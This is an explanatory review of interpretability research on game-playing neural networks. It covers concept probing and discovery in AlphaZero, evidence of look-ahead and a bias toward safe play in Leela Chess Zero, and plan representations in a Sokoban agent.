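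Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, reached a similar view from the way AlphaZero played. The team had copies from different stages of training play each other, and Kramnik studied 100 games from each pairing before seeing the team's measurements. The copy from 16,000 training steps misjudged material in complicated positions and lost pieces to the copy from 32,000. The copy from 64,000 steps handled king safety better than the one from 32,000. By 128,000 steps, AlphaZero could predict which attacks would fail, so it sometimes accepted a sacrificed piece, defended well and won. Because Kramnik judged from the games alone, his agreement with the measurements makes it more likely that AlphaZero learned about material before king safety.

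Other preferences depended on chance. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black often replies by either bringing out a knight or advancing a pawn on the edge of the board. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting weights. Two of the networks gave the knight move a probability of about 90 per cent, and the other two gave the pawn move a probability nearly as high. According to chess theory, there is no major difference between the two replies. This is the kind of arbitrary choice that Donald Hobson described in the discussion of Filan's Go challenge. No concept of good chess would explain why some of these networks prefer the knight move and others the pawn move.

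### Why a readable concept may not guide play

All these results are correlations, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. A probe for king safety might be detecting something that usually accompanies a safe king, such as the number of defenders nearby. The results for the value estimate have the same weakness. Material and the value estimate both depend on who is winning, so one would help predict the other even if the network never calculated material the way Stockfish does.

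The usual remedy is to change one concept while keeping the others fixed, but chess positions seldom allow this. Suppose an enemy rook attacks a queen that is shielding its own king. Moving the queen off that line removes the threat to it, but also puts the king in check and changes many other concepts. Researchers could instead edit the activations that the probe reads, as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT. McGrath and colleagues warned that such an edit might put the network in a state so unusual that its later calculations make no sense.

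### Finding concepts without naming them first

A probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined, so it cannot discover a new chess idea. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) starts from AlphaZero's choices instead. It defines a concept as a unit of knowledge and represents it as a direction in activation space, which is a list of numbers, v, with one number for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its number and adding the results, written v · z, gives the strength of the concept in a position.

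To find these directions, Schut and colleagues used the lines of play that AlphaZero's search explores. They assumed that AlphaZero prefers one line to another because the preferred line pursues some concept. The concept should then be stronger along the preferred line than along a rejected one. For each candidate concept, they solved this problem:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t from 1 to T

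Here z⁺(t) are the activations after t moves of the preferred line, z⁻(t) are the activations after t moves of the rejected line, and T is the length of the lines. Minimising the sum keeps most of the numbers in v at zero, so the direction involves few activations.

In an invented example, a layer has only three activations. After one move they are (5, 2, 1) in the preferred line and (3, 2, 4) in the rejected line. The direction (1, 0, 0) meets the condition because it gives strengths of 5 and 3, while (0, 0, 1) fails because it gives 1 and 4. A list of zeros would always meet the condition as written, so a working version must exclude it, for instance by requiring a minimum gap between the two strengths.

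Schut and colleagues reversed the inequality for plans that aim to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. They skipped pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because the choice between them might be arbitrary. They also added rejected lines that branch off later from the preferred one, which makes it harder for a meaningless direction to satisfy every condition.

Even so, meaningless directions are easy to find. With lines of 15 moves, one starting position gives fewer than 200 inequalities, while v has 16,384 adjustable numbers, so a solution may fit that position and mean nothing in any other. The method therefore relies heavily on the next step, in which the researchers discard most of the candidates.

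### Keeping concepts that are teachable and new

Schut and colleagues looked for candidate concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, so it would be expected to score about 61 per cent against the weaker one. The differences in their choices are likely to involve things AlphaZero learned late in training.

They then tested whether another network could learn each concept. For each candidate concept, they collected example positions, called prototypes, in which the preferred and rejected lines satisfied the same inequalities. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20 per cent of these positions. They trained it to match the final version's policy on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained other students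 on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to measure how much training on a stronger player's moves helps in general.

Students who studied prototypes improved much more on unseen prototypes than students who studied random positions. In 50 passes through a small set, they reached a level that would have taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play. But they also improved more than the other students on random positions, so some of what they learned was useful for chess in general rather than specific to the concept.

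The next filter removed concepts that were already present in human games. Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's network on positions from grandmasters' games and from its own, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They tried to rebuild each concept from the two sets and calculated

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error no matter how many basic directions they used. The first filter had removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates, and this one removed 27.1 per cent of the rest. About 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both.

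The novelty score is reasonable for choosing which ideas to study, but it does not prove that no person knows an idea. Human players may rarely reach the positions where the idea applies, or they may know it but consider it too risky. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that judging novelty is partly subjective, since a new idea can be closely related to familiar ones such as sacrificing a piece for long-term compensation.

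They also argued more broadly that AlphaZero knows things people do not. In layer 19, near the end of the main network, 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games produced activations that varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for human games. But a direction in which activations vary need not correspond to an idea, so the 412 extra directions are weak evidence of extra knowledge.

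### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero's puzzles

The four participants were all current or former world champions. In the first phase, each tried to find the best move in puzzles built from three or four concepts, usually with four puzzles per concept. In the second phase, they saw the same puzzles again with the lines AlphaZero chose. In the third, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random and never named or described the concepts. They gave each player different concepts to cover more of them in the study.

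An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The last column is in percentage points.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

Schut and colleagues give the fourth player's improvement as 6 points, but the scores they list differ by 9. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

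The players also wrote comments, describing AlphaZero's ideas as clever and interesting, and in some cases as new or unnatural. After seeing one solution, a player said the idea was very nice but hard to spot. These comments suggest that the puzzles were not simply familiar problems with difficult calculations.

### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

In one puzzle from the first phase, White has to choose its ninth move. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural move that brings out a piece and helps to control the centre. AlphaZero moves the bishop to g5 instead. If Black attacks it by advancing a pawn to h6, the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose. White has used an extra move to get there, but Black's pawn now stands on h6, which weakens the protection around Black's king.

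That pawn becomes important a few moves later. Black castles, the players exchange pieces on d4, and White's queen ends up there. Black then moves a knight to g4, which opens a bishop's attack on the queen. White leaves the queen where it is and takes the knight with a pawn. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop recaptures from e3. By the usual piece values, White has given up a queen worth 9 points for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together.

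According to Schut and colleagues, White is nevertheless better, because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. If that pawn were still on its original square, the same sacrifice would lose, which explains why AlphaZero moves to g5 first. A reader can check this explanation by having an engine evaluate the final position with the pawn on h6 and then on its original square.

In a second, quite different puzzle for this concept, White makes a quiet queen move to d2, preparing to give up a pawn in front of White's own king to gain space. The grandmaster missed this move as well but later explained that it stops a black knight from reaching e4, protects a pawn on f4 and puts the queen on a better square for the later pawn advance. Their score on this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

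Schut and colleagues describe what the puzzles share as a quiet move that improves a piece's position and prepares an unusual long-term sacrifice. They wrote this description themselves after finding the direction, and they admit that it may not fully capture the concept. It would fit many other positions, so someone who knew only the description might struggle to choose between the two bishop moves. Schut and colleagues also measured the direction's links to known concepts and found that it was connected to space and to recapturing pieces. These concepts match parts of the two plans but do not explain how the parts fit together.

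### What the players' higher scores show

The study counted AlphaZero's move as the correct answer, so it measured whether the players got better at predicting AlphaZero. This is the more informative form of the teaching test because the puzzles come from positions where even two strong versions of AlphaZero disagree. The players' general chess skill was not enough to solve most of the puzzles in the first phase.

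The sample is very small, though, and chance could account for a good part of the improvement. If increases and decreases were equally likely, there would be a 5 to 6 per cent chance of seeing an increase in at least eight of the ten concepts whose scores changed. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error seems too small. With eight increases, three ties and two decreases that add up to 11 extra puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. That would normally still be statistically significant, but the formula assumes that the scores for the 13 concepts are independent, and they came from only four players.

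The players could also have improved without learning the particular concepts. The second phase showed them what sort of move counted as correct. After a dozen examples in which the natural move was wrong, a player might start to distrust natural moves. Schut and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the gain. They reply that leading grandmasters already search constantly for surprising ideas, so a few puzzles are less likely to change how they approach a position. This is a fair point about how hard grandmasters search, but even a champion who always looks for surprising moves may not know in advance which kind AlphaZero favours.

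A control group like the one in the experiment with student networks would have helped to separate these explanations. Some grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's lines from random positions before attempting the concept puzzles. Few players of this standard are available, so the study could instead have tested each player on some concepts that the second phase had covered and some that it had not. If scores had risen equally on both, the players would have learned AlphaZero's general style rather than the individual concepts.

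Schut and colleagues also mention that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that players may have overthought some of them. Each phase had four puzzles per concept, so one unusually easy puzzle changes a score by 25 percentage points. They call their work a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger study.

The players' better scores also don't show whether the direction in the network produces AlphaZero's choice. The players saw only positions and lines that the direction had helped to select, and they could have learned a useful pattern from these even if AlphaZero's network relied on something else. A more direct test would weaken the direction in the network's activations and check whether AlphaZero stops preferring the bishop move to g5, while an equal change in an unrelated direction doesn't affect that preference.

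### Learning from examples without words

Schut and colleagues chose puzzles partly because chess players already learn by solving groups of positions with a common theme. Puzzles also avoid the risk that a verbal explanation will sound right and be wrong. However, a correct move shows little about what the player has understood. Someone may recognise that a position calls for a quiet bishop move without being able to say why, just as the athlete in Richard Ngo's example cannot put trained instincts into words. The grandmaster's reasons for the queen move are better evidence of understanding than the score alone, but that player had seen AlphaZero's lines and could have worked out the reasons from them.

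Been Kim, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on both AlphaZero studies, has shifted her interpretability research towards teaching people some of what networks have learned, and she used the grandmaster study to test whether this works. Her approach draws on the zone of proximal development, a term from education for what a learner can do with guidance but not yet alone. World champions were suitable students because ideas just beyond human chess knowledge might still be within their reach. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an extract on this research from a book by the reporter Grace Huckins. In Huckins's account, the players' comments suggested that they explicitly understood some of AlphaZero's ideas, but it was hard to judge how completely.

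Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies. In the bishop puzzle, a grandmaster could move the bishop directly to e3, try the queen sacrifice anyway, and see why it fails. Asking players to predict the result before they see it would also test their understanding more thoroughly than asking for the best move.

Teaching by puzzles may be harder outside games. Huckins points out that science has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle, and that scientists would probably be dissatisfied with a method they could not fully explain to colleagues. A chess player who reliably finds AlphaZero's move gains an advantage even if they cannot explain the move.

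## Leela Chess Zero: future moves represented inside the network

McGrath and colleagues used probes to detect from AlphaZero's activations whether checkmate was coming on the next move, but they did not test whether the network used this information to choose its moves. Jenner and colleagues tested for this kind of use in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine similar to AlphaZero. They switched off Leela's search and studied the policy alone to find out whether a single pass through the network takes future moves into account.

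A network might play well without representing future moves. A knight that attacks two pieces at once often wins one of them, and a network could learn to favour such moves by their shape on the board without working out what happens next. Thousands of patterns like this might add up to strong play. A program that used only a Leela policy, with no search, reached ratings above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

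### Tying activations to squares

Leela's transformer has 15 layers, each with 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. Information moves between squares through 24 attention heads in each layer. Each head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares, and each weight sets how much information one square receives from the other. At the end, the network scores a move using only the activations of the squares where the piece starts and lands.

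Because of this design, Jenner and colleagues could guess that if the network represents a future move, the information should be on the squares involved in that move. Interfering with those squares should then affect the choice of the present move more than interfering with others.

Each player's turn counts as one move here. The first move is the one Leela has to choose, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is Leela's next move. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6 with check. Black has to take it with the h-pawn, which opens the h-file, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Without the third move, the first would only lose a knight.

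### Choosing the positions

Jenner and colleagues started with about 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line. To find positions that simple pattern matching would not solve, they filtered the puzzles using a much smaller Leela network. They discarded a puzzle if the small network gave any of the player's winning moves a probability above 10 per cent. They also required the full network to give each of those moves at least 50 per cent, because a network that fails a puzzle may not represent the winning line. Finally, they required the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, which favours lines where the reply is obvious. About 22,500 puzzles passed.

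Activation patching also requires a second version of each board. The researchers generated a few hundred small changes per puzzle, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece, and picked one that made the winning move bad by the full network's evaluation but hardly affected the small network. In the knight puzzle, the change was on h6, between the rook's future square and Black's king, so it matters only to a player who intends to use that line.

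### Three kinds of evidence

In the first experiment, Jenner and colleagues patched one square in one layer at a time and measured the effect on the log odds of the winning move,

log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that the policy gives the move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50 per cent down to 13. For comparison, they looked at all the squares except this one, the changed square and the landing square of the first move, and took the largest effect in each puzzle. Those largest effects averaged only 0.55. This is a demanding control, because it sets one square chosen in advance against the best of 61.

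In the knight puzzle, the important square changed from layer to layer. In the early layers it was h6, where the boards differed, then h4, where the rook will land, and finally g6, where the knight lands on the first move.

The second experiment was a search for attention heads that carry this information. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) stood out. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights was the one that carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

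Other heads have weights that follow the way a particular piece moves. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the network calculates what a rook would do on h4, it could be using these heads. To test this, the researchers blocked the information leaving the third move's landing square, but only in the heads for the piece making that move. In 60 per cent of puzzles, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the same square in the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. This is the best evidence here that the network calculates consequences. A memorised pattern could make h4 an important square, but it less easily explains why the effect of blocking it depends so much on which piece will arrive there.

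Finally, they trained a probe to find the landing square of the third move. It gives each square y the score

(U h_y) · (V h_t)

where h_y is the list of activations at y, h_t is the list at the landing square of the first move, and U and V are learned tables that shorten each list to 32 numbers. The probe picks the square with the highest score. It was right in 92 per cent of test puzzles using activations from layer 12, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

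An untrained network is a weak baseline, since some simple feature of the position might also reveal the third move. The selection of puzzles makes this less likely, because the small network gave the third move less than 10 per cent probability even after the first two moves had been played. A probe trained on the small network's activations would still have been a better baseline.

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where look-ahead was especially likely. They describe the result as an existence proof and don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

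### Longer lines and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer puzzles and sorted them by which moves land on the same square. In a 112 puzzle, the first two moves land on the same square and the third on a different one, as in the knight puzzle. In a 123 puzzle, all three squares differ. L12H12 mattered most in the 112 puzzles, while patching any single attention head had little effect in the 123 puzzles.

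This sorting explains a weakness in the earlier results. The first two moves land on the same square in 83 per cent of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, compared with 47 per cent before filtering, because many of the hard puzzles begin with a sacrifice that the opponent accepts. In the other 17 per cent, most of the effects were smaller, and cutting the one important weight in L12H12 had less effect than cutting the other 4,095. The head therefore seems to matter mainly in lines where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and other kinds of look-ahead must rely on something else.

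The effect of patching the fifth move's landing square also depended on the type of line. It was strong in 11223 puzzles, where the opponent twice captures on the square the player has just moved to. There was hardly any effect in 11233 puzzles, where the player's last move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to. Cruz found the same pattern for the third, fifth and seventh moves and suggests that the network handles them similarly.

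Cruz concludes that the network considers moves up to the seventh, which is the player's fourth because the count includes both players' turns. The evidence for the seventh move is thin because probes rarely found its landing square, though they did so more often than on an untrained network. Cruz places this move near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

Neither study found that patching the landing square of an opponent's reply had much effect when it differed from the landing squares of the player's own moves. This is puzzling because a person who looks ahead spends much of the effort on what the opponent might do. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter. They also point out that if the network no longer represented the opponent's best defence, the first move would look no worse, so the measurement might not detect the loss. Cruz's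 probes could read the replies from the activations, so the information is present, but patching does not show what it is for.

Cruz also used 609 puzzles to study alternative lines. Corrupting the squares of one line often led the network to choose the first move of the other. The network therefore has information about more than one continuation. But this result does not show that it compares the two lines, because a network that scored each first move separately and played the highest-scoring one would also switch if that move's score fell enough.

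### Reading a move from every layer

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines what happens in puzzles it fails.

Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens, which feeds the activations from a middle layer directly to the part of the network that normally produces the final move. This shows which move the network would choose if its calculation stopped at that layer. Leela rescales its activations after every step, so they had to adapt the method to keep the later layers' rescaling and remove everything else those layers add.

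In the knight puzzle, the reading from layer 4 gives a 69 per cent probability to a rook move that attacks Black's queen. The knight move first ranks highest in layer 9. Its probability is 53 per cent in layer 12 and 71 per cent in the output.

The final part of the network was trained to use only the last layer's output, so the moves it produced from earlier layers might have been meaningless. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running games between players that each chose moves using a different layer. With layers numbered from 0 to 14, the ratings were 609 for layer 0, 1,082 for layer 10, 1,670 for layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. This steady rise with depth would be surprising if the moves from earlier layers were noise.

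The readings also revealed many positions in which a middle layer preferred the winning move but the output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using the same filters for difficulty and forced lines, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. They counted a forgotten puzzle only if the full network also gave more than 50 per cent probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been made, so that it could complete the winning line if the first move was played for it.

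### A mate in two that Leela misses

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. The table shows the logit lens's policy probabilities for four moves, in per cent, at different layers.

| Black's move | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 (wins) | 46 | 66 | 56 | 60 | 88 | 31 | 6 |
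| Queen takes on h2 | 24 | 24 | 26 | 23 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Queen retreats to c8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 37 |
| Queen retreats to d7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 25 |

The winning capture ranks first in every layer up to layer 13, but Leela then retreats the queen to c8. Stockfish evaluates the resulting position as losing for Black, by almost five pawns.

The early lead is probably not a result of look-ahead. In layer 0, the four possible queen captures share 98 per cent of the probability, which suggests a general bias towards captures, one of which happens to be right. The rise from 60 to 88 per cent in layer 12 may involve look-ahead, because that layer contains L12H12. When Sandmann and colleagues set the head's important weight to zero in this puzzle, the winning capture's probability in the output fell from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. So information about the third move raised the capture's probability,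 even though another move had a higher probability in the output.

### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three experiments on the forgotten puzzles, where a missed win might mean that look-ahead had failed. The results were much the same as on the solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Patching the landing square of the third move again had an unusually large effect. Cutting the one weight in L12H12 lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Probes were less accurate than on solved puzzles, but still found the third move most of the time.

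| | Solved puzzles | Forgotten puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Number of positions | 23,601 | 8,648 |
| Best accuracy of probes for the third move | 90% | 79% |
| Estimated chance of winning, before the first move | 63.0% | 21.6% |
| Estimated chance of winning, after the correct first move | 88.6% | 75.6% |

Many puzzles could lack look-ahead despite these averages, so Sandmann and colleagues also checked puzzles one at a time. They counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's square had a larger effect than 95 per cent of patches on random squares. This was true of 85.9 per cent of the forgotten puzzles they could test.

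To test whether look-ahead produced the correct answer in the middle layers, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the winning move still led in layer 13, and cut the weight in L12H12. The winning move lost its lead in 29.9 per cent of them, compared with 9.8 per cent when they cut the head's other 4,095 weights. Cutting a similar weight in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4 per cent. These figures are lower bounds because information can travel by other routes. However, the winning move kept its lead after both cuts in more than half of the puzzles, and simpler preferences, such as the one for captures, may explain some of those. There is good evidence that look-ahead found the answer and later layers overrode it in a substantial share of the forgotten puzzles, but not in all 8,648.

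Each layer first exchanges information between squares and then processes each square separately. In 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles, where the winning move ranked first at an earlier layer but not in the final output, the move still ranked first after the last exchange and was displaced only by the final processing step.

In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, Leela's value estimate is higher after the correct move than after the move Leela chose. Sandmann and colleagues measured this by playing each move on the board and running the network again on the resulting position. In the original position, the value estimate misses the win, just as the policy does. For example, its estimate of Black's chance of winning rises from 1.4 per cent before the queen captures on f1 to 99.8 per cent afterwards.

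### Steering away from safe play

In 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent Leela plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues proposed that the last layers favour safe play, which is usually sensible but fails in these puzzles.

They measured this preference with scoring formulas from Stockfish 8, the source of many of the concepts in the AlphaZero study. For a concept such as king safety, they calculated how much each legal move would change the score and averaged the changes using the policy's probabilities:

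preference = Σ π(m) × Δ(m)

Here π(m) is the probability of move m and Δ(m) is the change it makes. If a policy gives 70 per cent to a move that adds 20 points of king safety and 30 per cent to one that removes 30, its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = 5. Across 10,000 positions from games played by computers, early and middle layers tended to favour moves that create threats and expose the enemy king, while later layers tended to favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

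To test whether this preference causes the mistakes, the researchers calculated the direction in the activations that most increases it, then shifted the activations in the opposite direction. Shifting layer 13 against reducing the opponent's threats worked best. They chose this setting using a general collection of 10,000 Lichess puzzles. With it, Leela found the correct move in 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, excluding the 53 that were also in the general collection.

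Leela failed every forgotten puzzle before steering, so that figure cannot show whether steering also makes it fail puzzles it had solved. On the general collection, steering led Leela to solve 519 puzzles it had failed before, but also to fail 129 it had solved, about 1.5 per cent of its earlier successes. The share of puzzles solved rose from 88.6 to 92.5 per cent.

The 71.7 per cent result from steering supports the explanation, but less strongly than it appears to. The push was half as large as the average list of activations it was added to, which is a big change. In 98.3 per cent of forgotten puzzles the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so almost anything that makes the network more aggressive should help. Steering also solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved without it, and in those it cannot have been restoring an earlier layer's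 answer.

Sandmann and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. Random directions, with their strengths tuned in the same way, had far less effect. Concepts closely tied to captures, checks and sacrifices tended to work better as steering directions, but three of the four safety concepts worked better than this tendency predicts. Cutting the weights in L12H12 during steering could separate the two accounts more cleanly. This should make many of the recovered puzzles fail again if steering restores solutions that look-ahead produced, but should matter much less if steering only makes the network aggressive.

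The steering scores don't show that Leela would play better if it were less cautious, because they all come from puzzles, where a winning move always exists and is often aggressive. In ordinary games, most sacrifices are bad. Play based on the layer 13 readout, before the final layer, is about 600 rating points weaker than the full network.

The search that generates Leela's training targets does not favour these mistakes either. When Sandmann and colleagues ran it on the forgotten puzzles, it gave an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits to the correct move. Such positions were probably too rare in training to correct a habit that works in nearly all other positions. In play, the engine finds the forgotten moves with enough search, but it needs more than it would if it took its policy from layer 13.

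### Is it search?

Look-ahead here means that the network represents a future move and that this representation affects which move it chooses now. Search also requires exploring several lines, judging where each leads, and choosing between them. Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line and did not test for search, and Cruz's experiments on alternative lines do not settle whether the network searches.

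In the forgotten puzzles, the value estimates are evidence against a hidden search. If the network had explored the winning move and evaluated the result as well as it does one move later, it should have rated the starting position as good. Instead, it gave a 21.6 per cent chance of winning. Sandmann and colleagues averaged the estimates after every legal move, weighting each by the policy's probability for that move, and got 23.0 per cent. So the starting estimate roughly matches how Leela would fare if it picked moves at random from its own policy rather than playing the best move available.

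The network passes every position through the same 15 layers, so unlike a search program, it cannot spend longer on difficult positions. None of the three papers describes step by step how the network looks ahead within those layers. Other researchers have described planning in this way for a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

### A true claim and an incomplete explanation

Intervention tests with good controls support the claim that Leela looks ahead, and the forgotten puzzles do not refute it. But the puzzles show that a person who knew only that Leela looks ahead would often predict the wrong move. For example, most people who were told that Leela represents the mating line after the capture on f1 would wrongly expect it to capture.

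The explanation is more useful if it adds that the last layers favour safe moves, and that this preference sometimes outweighs the result of look-ahead. It then predicts which puzzles Leela will fail. In the general collection, 57 per cent of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26 per cent of solved ones. Leela does play some sacrifices, such as the knight sacrifice on g6, but the explanation does not predict which ones, because nobody has worked out how the network weighs look-ahead against its preference for safe moves.

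How often this matters depends heavily on the choice of positions. Forgotten puzzles make up 27 per cent of the two filtered sets together, but those filters favour hard tactical positions full of sacrifices. Judging by the steering results, only about 450 of the 10,000 puzzles in the general collection are forgotten, or less than 5 per cent. Even that collection contains only positions with one clearly best move, unlike most positions in a game. Running the same patching experiments on positions drawn at random from whole games would show how much of Leela's ordinary play depends on look-ahead.

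## A Sokoban agent: how a network builds and revises a plan

Researchers can use the weights of a network that plays Sokoban, a one-player puzzle game, to trace how a planned path grows from square to square and what happens when the path reaches a wall. The studies of Leela Chess Zero, a much larger network, did not trace how it works out future moves.

### Why Sokoban needs planning

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls and open floor, with several boxes and a target for each. The player moves up, down, left or right and has to get every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and the level becomes unsolvable unless that corner is a target. A box can also block the way to another one, so the player has to choose the right order for moving the boxes as well as the right routes.

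*SokoBench* (2026), a test of planning for language models, describes Sokoban as PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. No known method solves every large level in a reasonable time.

Research on this agent mostly uses a public collection of levels, each with four boxes on a 10-by-10 grid that includes the outer walls. Its medium levels are those that one trained network failed to solve in ten attempts. Its hard levels are medium ones that a stronger network also failed to solve.

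### Extra time to compute

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the agent's network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). The agent learns by reinforcement, with a large reward for solving a level, smaller rewards for pushing boxes onto targets, and a small penalty for every step. It has no program for simulating moves and does no search outside the network.

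The usual version has three layers with 32 channels each, and each channel has one activation per square, as in KataGo's network. To update a square, a layer takes weighted sums of the activations on that square and its eight neighbours. The small table of weights for each sum is called a kernel, and the network applies the same kernels to every square. It runs through its three layers three times for each move. Unlike Leela's network, it also keeps activations from one move to the next, so it can continue an earlier calculation.

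Guez and colleagues tested for planning by studying their agent's behaviour, without looking inside the network. They argued that an agent that plans should cope with new layouts, learn from fairly few examples and do better with more time. Their agent solved 99 per cent of ordinary test levels, compared with 96 per cent for the next best network. It had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by just 3.5 per cent on levels with seven.

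To test the effect of extra computing time, researchers held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept computing. The agent then solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler network with a memory but no grid of activations did not improve.

These "thinking steps" add no new information, because the position stays the same. The improvement is therefore hard to explain if the network simply matches positions to moves. But the network starts each level with an empty memory, and behaviour alone can't rule out that it needs a few steps to fill that memory before its rules of thumb work properly.

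### Reading the plan as arrows

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC agent and used linear probes to look for its plan. For each square, one probe predicted the direction the agent would next push a box off that square, or "never" if it would not do so again. A second probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square. Each probe used only the 32 activations that one layer has for the square, so with five possible answers it needed 160 weights.

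The probes did far better than similar probes trained on the level itself instead of the activations. Adding the activations of the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network stores its plan for each square in that square's activations. This makes the plan easy to draw. Bush and colleagues put an arrow on each square where the probe predicted a push, and the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

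At the start of a level, the paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often with several growing at once. In one level, the arrows first followed a short but impossible route, then changed to a longer one. Over five thinking steps, the arrows matched the agent's later moves increasingly well.

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. They added the probe's "never" direction to the activations on the short route and a single arrow at the start of the long one. The network had to fill in the rest of the long route. For comparison, they made changes of similar size with random probes. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route, in per cent.

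| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, trained probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Player's route, random probe | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Interventions with random probes had widely varying results, so they can sometimes divert the agent too. The trained probes were still much more effective, especially in the third layer. The 200 levels used for each kind of intervention came from only 25 designs, which were rotated and reflected.

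Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a similar test on another DRC agent, using ordinary hard levels. Their probe for boxes predicted at least 90 per cent of pushes 50 steps in advance. Editing the activations to change a box's direction worked in 49.3 per cent of cases. The figure rose to 82.5 per cent when they tried all three other directions and counted a case as a success if any of them worked without pushing the box into an obvious dead end. For the player's direction, the two figures were 7.1 and 20.7 per cent. This suggests the network mainly plans where the boxes will go and works out the player's movements from that.

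### Why the agent paces

The agent sometimes walks in a loop and returns to its starting point without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), an account of this research by the non-profit FAR.AI, describes a level in which the agent starts by pacing. If it is given thinking steps before it moves, it takes a more direct path to the solution.

Taufeeque and colleagues propose that training encourages pacing because it gives the network time to improve its plan before a push it cannot undo. They recorded 13,702 loops on medium levels, and most of these loops began within the first five steps. On hard levels, the probe's score for the plan averaged 51 per cent at the start of a loop, compared with 68 per cent at the same point in other games. The score then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during loops and by 0.60 outside them.

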